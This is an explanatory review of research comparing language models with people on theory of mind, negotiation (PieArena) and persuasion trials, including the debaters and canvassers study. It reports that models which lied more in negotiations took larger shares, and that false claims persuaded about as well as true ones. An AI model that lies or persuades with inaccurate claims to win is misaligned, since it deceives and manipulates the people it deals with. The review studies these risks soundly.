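In *SimpleToM*, the model is still an observer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument that most benchmarks test only "literal" theory of mind, the ability to state what someone thinks or will do. A model with this ability could correctly predict that its opponent in rock-paper-scissors will play rock, but still play scissors and lose.

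*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on matching tasks. One goal is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and the laptop in reception, while she believes the laptop is in the break room. One solution is to put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Olivia doesn't see the last move, so she still believes the laptop is in the break room. Harder goals combine up to three such requirements or involve what one character thinks another believes.

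For the question version, the team generated a story in which the goal comes about and asked about each part of it, such as where Olivia thinks the laptop is. A model passed only if it answered every question correctly. The table gives results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Test-taker | Answered every question correctly | Achieved the goal by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
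| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| People | Not tested | 54.8% |

The four models rank in opposite orders in the two columns. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the questions and lowest on the action task, while GPT-5 did the reverse. Anyone who had used the question scores to pick a model for the action task would have picked the worst of the four. However, the question scores are close together, and four models are too few to establish a general pattern.

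GPT-5's answers were also a poor guide to which goals it could achieve. It achieved the goal 82% of the time when it answered every question about a task correctly, and 73% of the time when it got at least one wrong. Slater and colleagues can't explain this, but they suggest that newer models may handle tasks presented as actions better because developers increasingly train them to act.

The gap between answering and acting may come partly from the difficulty of planning. Acting requires several moves that together satisfy all the conditions, and a model that understands Olivia perfectly could still lose track of the laptop. The true-belief tasks suggest a different problem, because Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, achieved about 88% of those goals but only one of the 440 involving a false belief. People usually form true beliefs if they are in the room when something happens, so a model can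 often give someone a true belief without working out what anyone has missed.

The human baseline came from 40 Prolific participants, who each did 15 tasks after passing two practice tasks. People had done unexpectedly badly in a text-only pilot, so the team gave participants a display for dragging characters and objects between rooms, while the models worked in text. This follows Firestone's advice to give people and machines the versions of a task that suit them. GPT-5 still led by 25 points on false beliefs, and was about equal with people on true beliefs.

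The tasks leave out much of what makes people hard to deal with. The characters go wherever the test-taker sends them, have no wishes of their own, and believe only what they have seen. Slater and colleagues list these limits and don't claim that GPT-5 would beat people at influencing beliefs in real life.

### Do better test scores lead to better conversations?

Another way to test the inference is to raise a model's score on theory-of-mind benchmarks and see whether it then deals better with people. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They used two kinds of extra training and two kinds of prompt, one of which asks the model to take the other person's perspective. These techniques had improved both models' scores on existing benchmarks.

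None of them produced a statistically significant improvement when the models helped simulated users with mathematics, science and moral questions, programming or editing. On the school and college questions, for instance, GPT-4o's overall score was 83.2% before and at most 83.4% after. This result is not very surprising, because most of these tasks need little theory of mind.

The emotional-support tasks are more relevant. On these, GPT-4o improved significantly on every quality the team measured, such as empathy and listening, but the gains were small, at most about 0.2 points on overall scores of around 7.5. Extra training also made Llama worse on safety and ethics. The team then asked 100 Prolific participants to discuss a personally relevant problem, such as a job crisis, and rank several models' replies in each of three rounds. The team concluded that the improvements were often too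 small for people to notice.

This is fairly direct evidence against assuming that benchmark gains carry over to conversation. It doesn't show that theory of mind is useless in conversation, because the techniques may have taught the models to answer test questions without much improving their understanding. A larger improvement in a stronger model might also be easier to notice.

Simulated users are another common weakness. *SI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of social intelligence, criticises earlier interactive tests for using scripted scenarios and simulated partners, which lack the style and changing strategies of real people.

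### Negotiating with business students

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate with students at the end of negotiation courses at an elite American business school. Each side gets private instructions that state what every possible agreement is worth to it, and what walking away is worth. Because these payoffs are fixed in advance, the result doesn't depend on annotators' opinions about who negotiated well.

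The main measure is the pie share. A negotiator's surplus is the value of the deal to them minus what they would get without one. The two surpluses together make up the pie, and each side's pie share is its surplus divided by the total:

*p*₁ = *s*₁ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂)

Suppose a seller can get $500,000 for a building from another buyer, and the buyer can get an equally good building for $700,000. The pie is $200,000. If they agree on $620,000, the seller gains $120,000, a pie share of 60%, and the buyer gains $80,000, a pie share of 40%.

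In 23 of the study's 167 human sessions, pairs of students negotiated a job offer. They had to settle several issues, such as salary, location and start date, so both sides could gain by trading what mattered less to them for what mattered more. Students created 87.4% of the maximum possible joint value on average. Two copies of GPT-5 created 96.0%, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 created 80.0%. Copies of the same model may interpret each other's messages unusually well, so these scores don't show how much value either model would create with a person.

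In the other 144 sessions, students negotiated with GPT-5, exchanging text messages for up to six rounds. The table gives the results for balanced subsets of the sessions that ended in a deal.

| Case | Sessions | Analysed | Students' pie share | GPT-5's pie share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a property | 89 | 68 | 39.7% | 60.3% |
| Job offer with several issues | 55 | 40 | 53.8% | 46.2% |

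The property case was an exercise in the last lecture. The two sides always had $200,000 to divide, and GPT-5 took about $120,600 on average, a statistically significant lead. In about half the sessions, extra prompts made GPT-5 summarise the other side's priorities and plan its next move before each message. Its share was 62% with these prompts and 58% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

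However, the students were always the seller and GPT-5 always the buyer, so the lead could partly reflect an advantage for buyers. In another of the study's price bargains, between a homeowner and a contractor, Zhu and colleagues had models negotiate with each other in both roles. Using a statistical model, they estimated the advantage of one role at 0.47, which corresponds to a pie share of 1 / (1 + *e*^−0.47), or about 62%, for the negotiator in that role when both are equally skilled. If the property case favoured buyers as much, the role alone could explain GPT-5's 60.3%. Having some students play the buyer would have shown whether it did.

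The job-offer case was better balanced, with students randomly assigned to be the recruiter or the candidate. They did it as a take-home assignment shortly after coaching on this type of negotiation. Students took slightly more of the pie than GPT-5, but the 95% confidence interval for their share, 44.5% to 62.9%, includes an even split, so the difference is not statistically significant. Given the sample size, a big difference is unlikely, but either side could have a modest advantage. GPT-5 always had the extra planning prompts in this case, so the result applies only to GPT-5 with that help.

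The study's $200 lottery prize for completed deals could have encouraged some students to settle for poor terms, although they also had to analyse their performance for the course. All the students came from one school, and they faced only one model, GPT-5, from August 2025. Even if trained students are fair stand-ins for professionals, most people have never taken a negotiation course. In-person bargaining also involves tone of voice, facial expressions and sometimes years of acquaintance.

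Even so, the results suggest that a low score on an observer test does not necessarily mean a model has poor social skills. Trained negotiators did not easily beat GPT-5, even though it was right only 40% of the time on *SimpleToM* about whether someone's behaviour was reasonable.

Pie share, the portion of the available value a negotiator wins, is also an incomplete measure of dealing well with people. When models negotiated with each other over several issues, those that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share, and those with a better reputation tended to take a smaller one. Both effects were small, about two percentage points for a typical difference between opponents. The lie counts and reputation scores came from other AI models, whose ratings agreed fairly well with those of two human annotators. Pie share in a one-off negotiation leaves out later consequences,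 since someone who discovers a lie may refuse to deal with the negotiator again.

Negotiation also doesn't seem to be a single skill. Without the extra prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first of 13 models in the job-offer case and 11th in the negotiation between homeowner and contractor. If success in one negotiation is a poor predictor of success in another, a multiple-choice test about other people's conversations is unlikely to predict both.

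### What observer tests are good for

Observer tests are much cheaper to run than live studies because nobody has to talk to the model. Every test-taker also gets the same story. In a live negotiation, a model's result depends partly on its partner, so a model paired with generous students will look better than one paired with stubborn students.

The cause of a failure is also easier to find in observer tests. Strachan and colleagues changed the wording of one question and found that GPT-4 understood the faux pas but avoided committing to an answer. A poor deal is harder to diagnose, because the negotiator may have misread the other side, conceded too soon or added up wrongly. GPT-4.1 correctly calculated the value of its own deal in only 5.4% of the multi-issue negotiations in *PieArena*. A low pie share for such a model may reflect bad arithmetic more than poor understanding of its opponent.

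The case for interactive tests is that they measure something closer to what people care about. They don't need an answer key for what a character "really" intends, and they get harder as the opponent improves. They can also reveal skills and failures that don't appear in answers to questions, as the reversed ranking of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 shows.

Slater and colleagues recommend starting with simple, controlled tasks and adding realistic features one at a time, rather than starting with a realistic situation and working out afterwards which abilities mattered. Their approach is slower, but pairing each action with a matching set of questions lets researchers see where a model's actions don't match its answers. For someone deciding whether to let a model negotiate or counsel people, a realistic trial is still the better guide, and observer tests can help explain its results.

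The most direct check would be to give the same negotiators an observer test and see whether their scores predict their pie shares. About 85 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and the property case in *PieArena* had 89 student sessions. The check is harder to run on models because each model counts as only one test-taker. With the study's 13 models, the correlation would have to be about 0.7 for the same chance of detection.

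## How persuasive are models compared with people, and who are the people?

Persuasion is a more direct test of how well a model deals with people, because researchers can check whether a conversation changed someone's mind. How the model compares with people still depends on which human persuaders the researchers choose.

### Measuring a change of mind

Most trials follow the same steps. The persuadees, whose minds someone is trying to change, first rate how much they agree with a claim, such as a proposed policy. Researchers then randomly assign each persuadee to a persuasive conversation with a model, one with a person, or a control condition, such as a chat about an unrelated topic. Afterwards the persuadees rate their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the average change in a persuasion group minus the average change in the control group.

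Suppose three groups all start with an average agreement of 40 on a 100-point scale. Afterwards, the average is 54 for those who talked to a model, 49 for those who talked to a person and 42 for the control group. Compared with the control group, the model's effect is 12 points and the human effect is 7, so the model leads by 5. Someone could also call the model "71% more persuasive", which is true but makes the difference sound bigger.

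A control group shows whether a model persuades people, but not whether it does so better than a person would. The largest study of this kind, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had no human persuaders. It had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 British adults. It found that a conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model, and that the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5.

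To compare how persuasive people and models are, a study needs to test both in the same format. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used different formats. Some participants chatted with a model for up to 500 seconds, while others watched a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate. If the models changed more minds in such a design, the cause could be the extra time or the chance to answer objections.

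### Debates and quizzes against online workers

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or each other online for ten minutes. Participants argued a randomly assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear uniforms, and rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation.

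When GPT-4 had these personal facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between people. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean GPT-4 persuaded 81% more people. Salvi and colleagues convert the result to a 64% chance that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent, leaving out ties (1.81 / 2.81). Without the personal facts, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a person's, but the confidence interval ran from 16% lower to 77% higher, so it may have been no more persuasive than people.

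The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal facts than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in an author correction because the difference was not statistically significant after they fixed a calculation error (*p* = 0.07). The study is still evidence that GPT-4 with personal facts beat these opponents, but the facts may not have been the reason. In the much larger 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added only about 0.4 points on average.

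The human opponents were Prolific participants who were paid about $3. They received no bonus for persuading anyone, and some had to defend a position they didn't hold. Participants tended to move further from their opponent's side in every condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal facts about them. Someone trained to avoid provoking that reaction might have been a much stronger human baseline.

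In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for success to motivate them. In their main study, 708 people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another Prolific participant, and 180 took it alone. The researchers told the persuader which of each question's two possible answers to argue for, whether or not it was correct. Quiz takers, who earned money for correct answers, chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a person.

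Those percentages include answers that people would have given anyway, so they need to be compared with the control group, who worked alone and got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did, so Claude lowered accuracy about twice as much as the human persuaders.

Claude's lead over human persuaders fell from about 13 points on the first question to roughly four by the tenth. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers, which suggests that quiz takers learned to distrust it. Human persuaders showed no such decline. A trial with a single question would have overstated Claude's advantage over people in a longer exchange. The result also depended on the model. Liu and colleagues later tested DeepSeek v3 and found no significant overall lead over the same human persuaders.

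Paying people for success motivates them but doesn't make them good at persuading. These persuaders wrote about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. An experienced teacher or salesperson might have given fuller reasons and done better.

### An average of seven studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the debates and an earlier version of the quiz study. Because the studies used different scales, the meta-analysis converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between the model and human averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

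The pooled *g* was 0.02 in the models' favour, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, models would lead people by half a point, with a plausible range from about one point behind to two points ahead.

The average across the 12 comparisons doesn't describe any particular situation well, because about 76% of the variation between the results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. It therefore doesn't show that models and people are equally persuasive. Seven of the comparisons used single written messages instead of conversations. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the search for studies ended in May 2025.

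The average also mixes very different human persuaders, from Prolific debaters to a public-health authority whose vaccination messages were compared with GPT-3's. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes another study from that period, which found GPT-4's political messages about as persuasive as those of professional consultants. Matching consultants is more impressive than matching someone paid $3, but a pooled average doesn't reflect that difference.

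Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation with a statistical model that included the AI model, the topic and the format. Their analysis suggested that AI models do better in conversation than with single messages. They warn that 12 results are too few for so many factors, so this finding is best treated as a hypothesis for larger trials to test.

### Tournament winners, debaters and canvassers

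*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much the choice of people matters. It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees across four experiments. In the first three, persuadees discussed one of ten British policy issues with a person or a model, typically for about 14 minutes, without being told which it was. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

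The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The models moved opinions about 13 points.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Effect | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Prolific workers | 132 | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
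| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 an hour, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour, about 8 more hours of preparation | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Every group except the random workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament and debating groups also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they compared with the models. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten issues they expected to argue best.

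The models' lead was half as large against elite debaters as against random workers, but they stayed ahead of both. A team that tested only random workers could have reported that models were almost three times as persuasive as people. With only elite debaters, the figure would have been about one and a half times. Both figures would be accurate, but only the second is a good measure of how models compare with skilled persuaders.

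Coaching let the debaters practise against a model and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance. (The table's last row comes from a separate analysis of the coaching experiment. By that method, the uncoached debaters trailed by 6.0 points instead of 4.6.)

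Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments, because an average can hide exceptional individuals. None of the 318 estimates was above the models' average. Their main method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, so it could miss an exceptional persuader who had only about 20 conversations. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the models' average, but chance alone would produce about 16 if everyone were as persuasive as the models.

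The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to Save the Children after talking to a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence.

This is strong evidence that models can beat more than careless amateurs, but it doesn't cover every kind of expert. Debaters train to win arguments, and canvassers usually work face to face, where they can use their voice and expression. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. So might someone the audience already knows and trusts, such as a friend or family doctor.

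### How much of the lead is speed?

In the first experiment, the debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one. The models wrote 294 words in less than a second. To see how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the models and shortened their messages to match the debaters' averages. The models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

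They attribute the lead mainly to how many factual claims a fast writer can fit into a conversation. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed models about 12. Groups that made more claims, whether people or models, changed opinions more.

The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. The slowed models made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and held longer conversations, but were no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better claims or made better use of each one.

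The debates run by Salvi and colleagues had a similar result. Their instructions limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage, so the human opponents wrote more than it did. With that limit and no personal facts about its opponents, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than they were.

The fair comparison depends on the claim. If the question is who argues better with the same number of words, Firestone's advice to match the constraints on people and machines supports the slowed version. The unrestricted version is more relevant to a campaign deciding whether to use a model or hire people to type messages, because nobody would slow the model down. That comparison may still understate what people can do, since the experiment blocked pasting and real campaigners can paste in prepared text.

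In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Persuadees' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of the partner's writing was false. A model's lead in persuasion is therefore not evidence that it has the better case.

### Recognising a tactic and changing a mind

These results seem to conflict with *PersuasiveToM*, where Yu and colleagues found that graduate students correctly named a persuader's intention 78% of the time and GPT-4o only 46%. In the 2025 study of 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points, about as much as the elite debaters did a year later on different issues (8.3 points).

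Both results can be true because the tasks are different. The benchmark tests whether a solver can label someone else's remark, for instance as an appeal to scarcity, which a persuader doesn't need to do. Someone who gives Alice five good reasons to visit the botanical garden may convince her without being able to name the principle behind any of them.

Psychological tactics may also matter less for models than plain information. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions, telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best. Two well-known psychological strategies did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal stories.

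Choosing what to say to a particular person is a different skill from labelling a tactic or changing a mind. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) isolates this skill in a game. The persuader wants the target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all the effects, while the target knows only some and starts out preferring another proposal. The target will switch to the persuader's proposal after learning two particular facts, but will choose the third proposal after learning everything, so the persuader has to select which facts to reveal.

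In the harder version, the persuader must ask what the target knows and wants, while in the easier one this information is on the screen. The table shows how often people and OpenAI's o3 succeeded.

| Target | Must ask: people | Must ask: o3 | On screen: people | On screen: o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bot that responds only to relevant facts | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| A person playing an assigned role | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
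| A person with their own views | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

Against the bot, o3 did no better than chance when it had to ask questions. It asked fewer questions than people did and disclosed about twice as many facts. When the targets were people, it did at least as well as the human persuaders. Its leads over them were statistically significant in the easier version but not in the harder one.

Human targets made the task easier because they could volunteer what they wanted, which the bot never did. They could also pick the persuader's proposal when two looked equally good, while the bot always kept its first choice. Moore and colleagues also worked out how the bot would have responded to the conversations with role-playing targets. In the harder version, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal in only 2% of games, whether the persuader was a person or o3. The human persuaders, like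 o3, mostly succeeded without the careful selection of facts that the bot required.

The game is good evidence that a model can persuade people without first working out what they know and want. It is weaker evidence that o3 can't work those things out. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may have had trouble planning several steps ahead or dealing with such an unhelpful partner. The human baseline is also modest. The Prolific participants did no better against the bot when the answers to their questions were already on the screen, so many of them may not have understood how to use the information. The samples with human targets were small, and the 94% comes from only 18 games.

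Nobody has tested whether *PersuasiveToM*'s three students can persuade someone. They might be excellent at naming tactics but no better than the random Prolific workers at using them.

### A percentile from ChangeMyView

OpenAI has used another kind of human baseline for persuasion, based on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Users post an opinion with their reasons, invite others to change their mind, and award a "delta" to replies that succeed. OpenAI had its models write replies to such posts, asked people to rate how persuasive the replies were, and reported the models' percentile among human replies. At the 80th percentile, a model's reply would get a better rating than a randomly chosen human reply about 80% of the time.

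A percentile does not show the size of a lead. If nearly all human replies had ratings between 3.0 and 3.2 out of 5, a model that averaged 3.3 would rank near the top but be only slightly better than most people. The percentile also depends on which human replies are in the sample. Replies that earned a delta are a much harder standard than all replies, many of which may be quick or careless.

Readers can also rate an argument highly without changing their minds. Hölbling and colleagues point out that ratings of how persuasive a message seems may overestimate its real effect, and where a study offered a choice of measures, they used those closer to actual beliefs or behaviour. A high percentile on ChangeMyView is therefore weaker evidence of persuasion than a randomised trial that asks people their opinion before and after.

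### When the persuadee is a model

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a language model as the persuadee. Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, did this to train small models to persuade. Their method has the persuader list likely objections and estimate how strongly the other side holds each one. After each exchange, the persuadee model rates its agreement with the claim, and separately with the opposite claim, from 0 to 4. The score is

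*S* = 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) / 8

If the persuadee first rates the claim 1 and its opposite 3, *S* is 0.25. If it rates both 2 after the conversation, *S* is 0.5, a shift of 25 points. A model may agree with both a claim and its opposite, and rating both sides reduces this problem.

One persuader trained this way shifted persuadees by 17.5 points on average, compared with 12.5 for the much larger GPT-4o. But the result depended heavily on the persuadee. Averaged over three sets of topics, GPT-4o shifted Llama 3.1 by about 3 points and Phi-4 by about 24. Training raised the small persuader's effect by about 11 points on Qwen2.5, the persuadee used in training, but by less than one point on Phi-4. Training raised the effect of a second persuader, built on a different model, by about 11 points on Phi-4, so the gains can carry over, but a persuader may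 partly learn what works on one particular model.

Han and colleagues defend the method by reporting that models and people judge persuasion very consistently. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) found a different result with a more demanding test. It paired 3,016 ChangeMyView replies that had earned a delta with replies to the same post that had not. Eight models each played the original poster and decided, one reply at a time, whether the reply had changed their mind.

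Half of the replies had succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right about 59% of the time (kappa 0.18), and the worst about 54%. Some models accepted far too many replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three quarters of those that had failed with the real poster. GLM-4.7 made the opposite error, rejecting more than 60% of the replies that had succeeded.

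Replies that raised points absent from the original post tended to do better with people but worse with models. Models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility, such as professional experience. The models agreed with one another much more than with the posters, so averaging several of them wouldn't remove the bias.

The two findings are compatible, because judging whether an argument is persuasive is easier than predicting whether it will change one stranger's mind. That prediction might be hard for people too, since a delta depends on the poster's mood, knowledge and willingness to admit a change of mind, none of which is visible in the text. Without a human baseline for the same task, we can't tell from a kappa of 0.18 whether people would do better. The score is still low enough to show that these models are poor substitutes for the people being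 persuaded, because arguments that persuade a model may not persuade a person.

### Beyond a single paid chat

The effects on opinion mostly fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of the change remained one month after a conversation with GPT-4o. In the follow-up to the 2026 experiments, 2,782 people rated their opinions again after five to ten months. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be zero. This left the models ahead by only 1.5 points. The models' effect on donations had disappeared when people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Repeated conversations might produce a more lasting change, or people might grow suspicious, as Claude's quiz takers seem to have done.

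Changing an opinion is also different from changing behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier study cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested whether conversations with models could get people to sign real petitions. Effects on opinions and on actions could be unrelated, and conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act. That makes Claude's success with donations more notable, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is an easy decision and a weak guide to who would win a vote or secure a monthly donation.

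The people being persuaded had all signed up for a paid study and gave a stranger several minutes of attention, which a canvasser on a doorstep or a chatbot on a website might never get. In the 2026 experiments, they also didn't know whether they were talking to a model. The evidence on whether knowing would matter is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated made no difference, while *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes a study in which such labels could make messages less persuasive.

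All of these human-model conversations were in text, as were the students' negotiations with GPT-5 in *PieArena*. Text suits models because they can write a long message almost instantly. In speech, a model would have to talk at a pace people can follow, so it might lose much of its speed advantage. The slowed models tied with the coached debaters, which suggests a spoken contest could be close, though that trial was also in writing. A trial comparing voice models with professional persuaders would test this directly.
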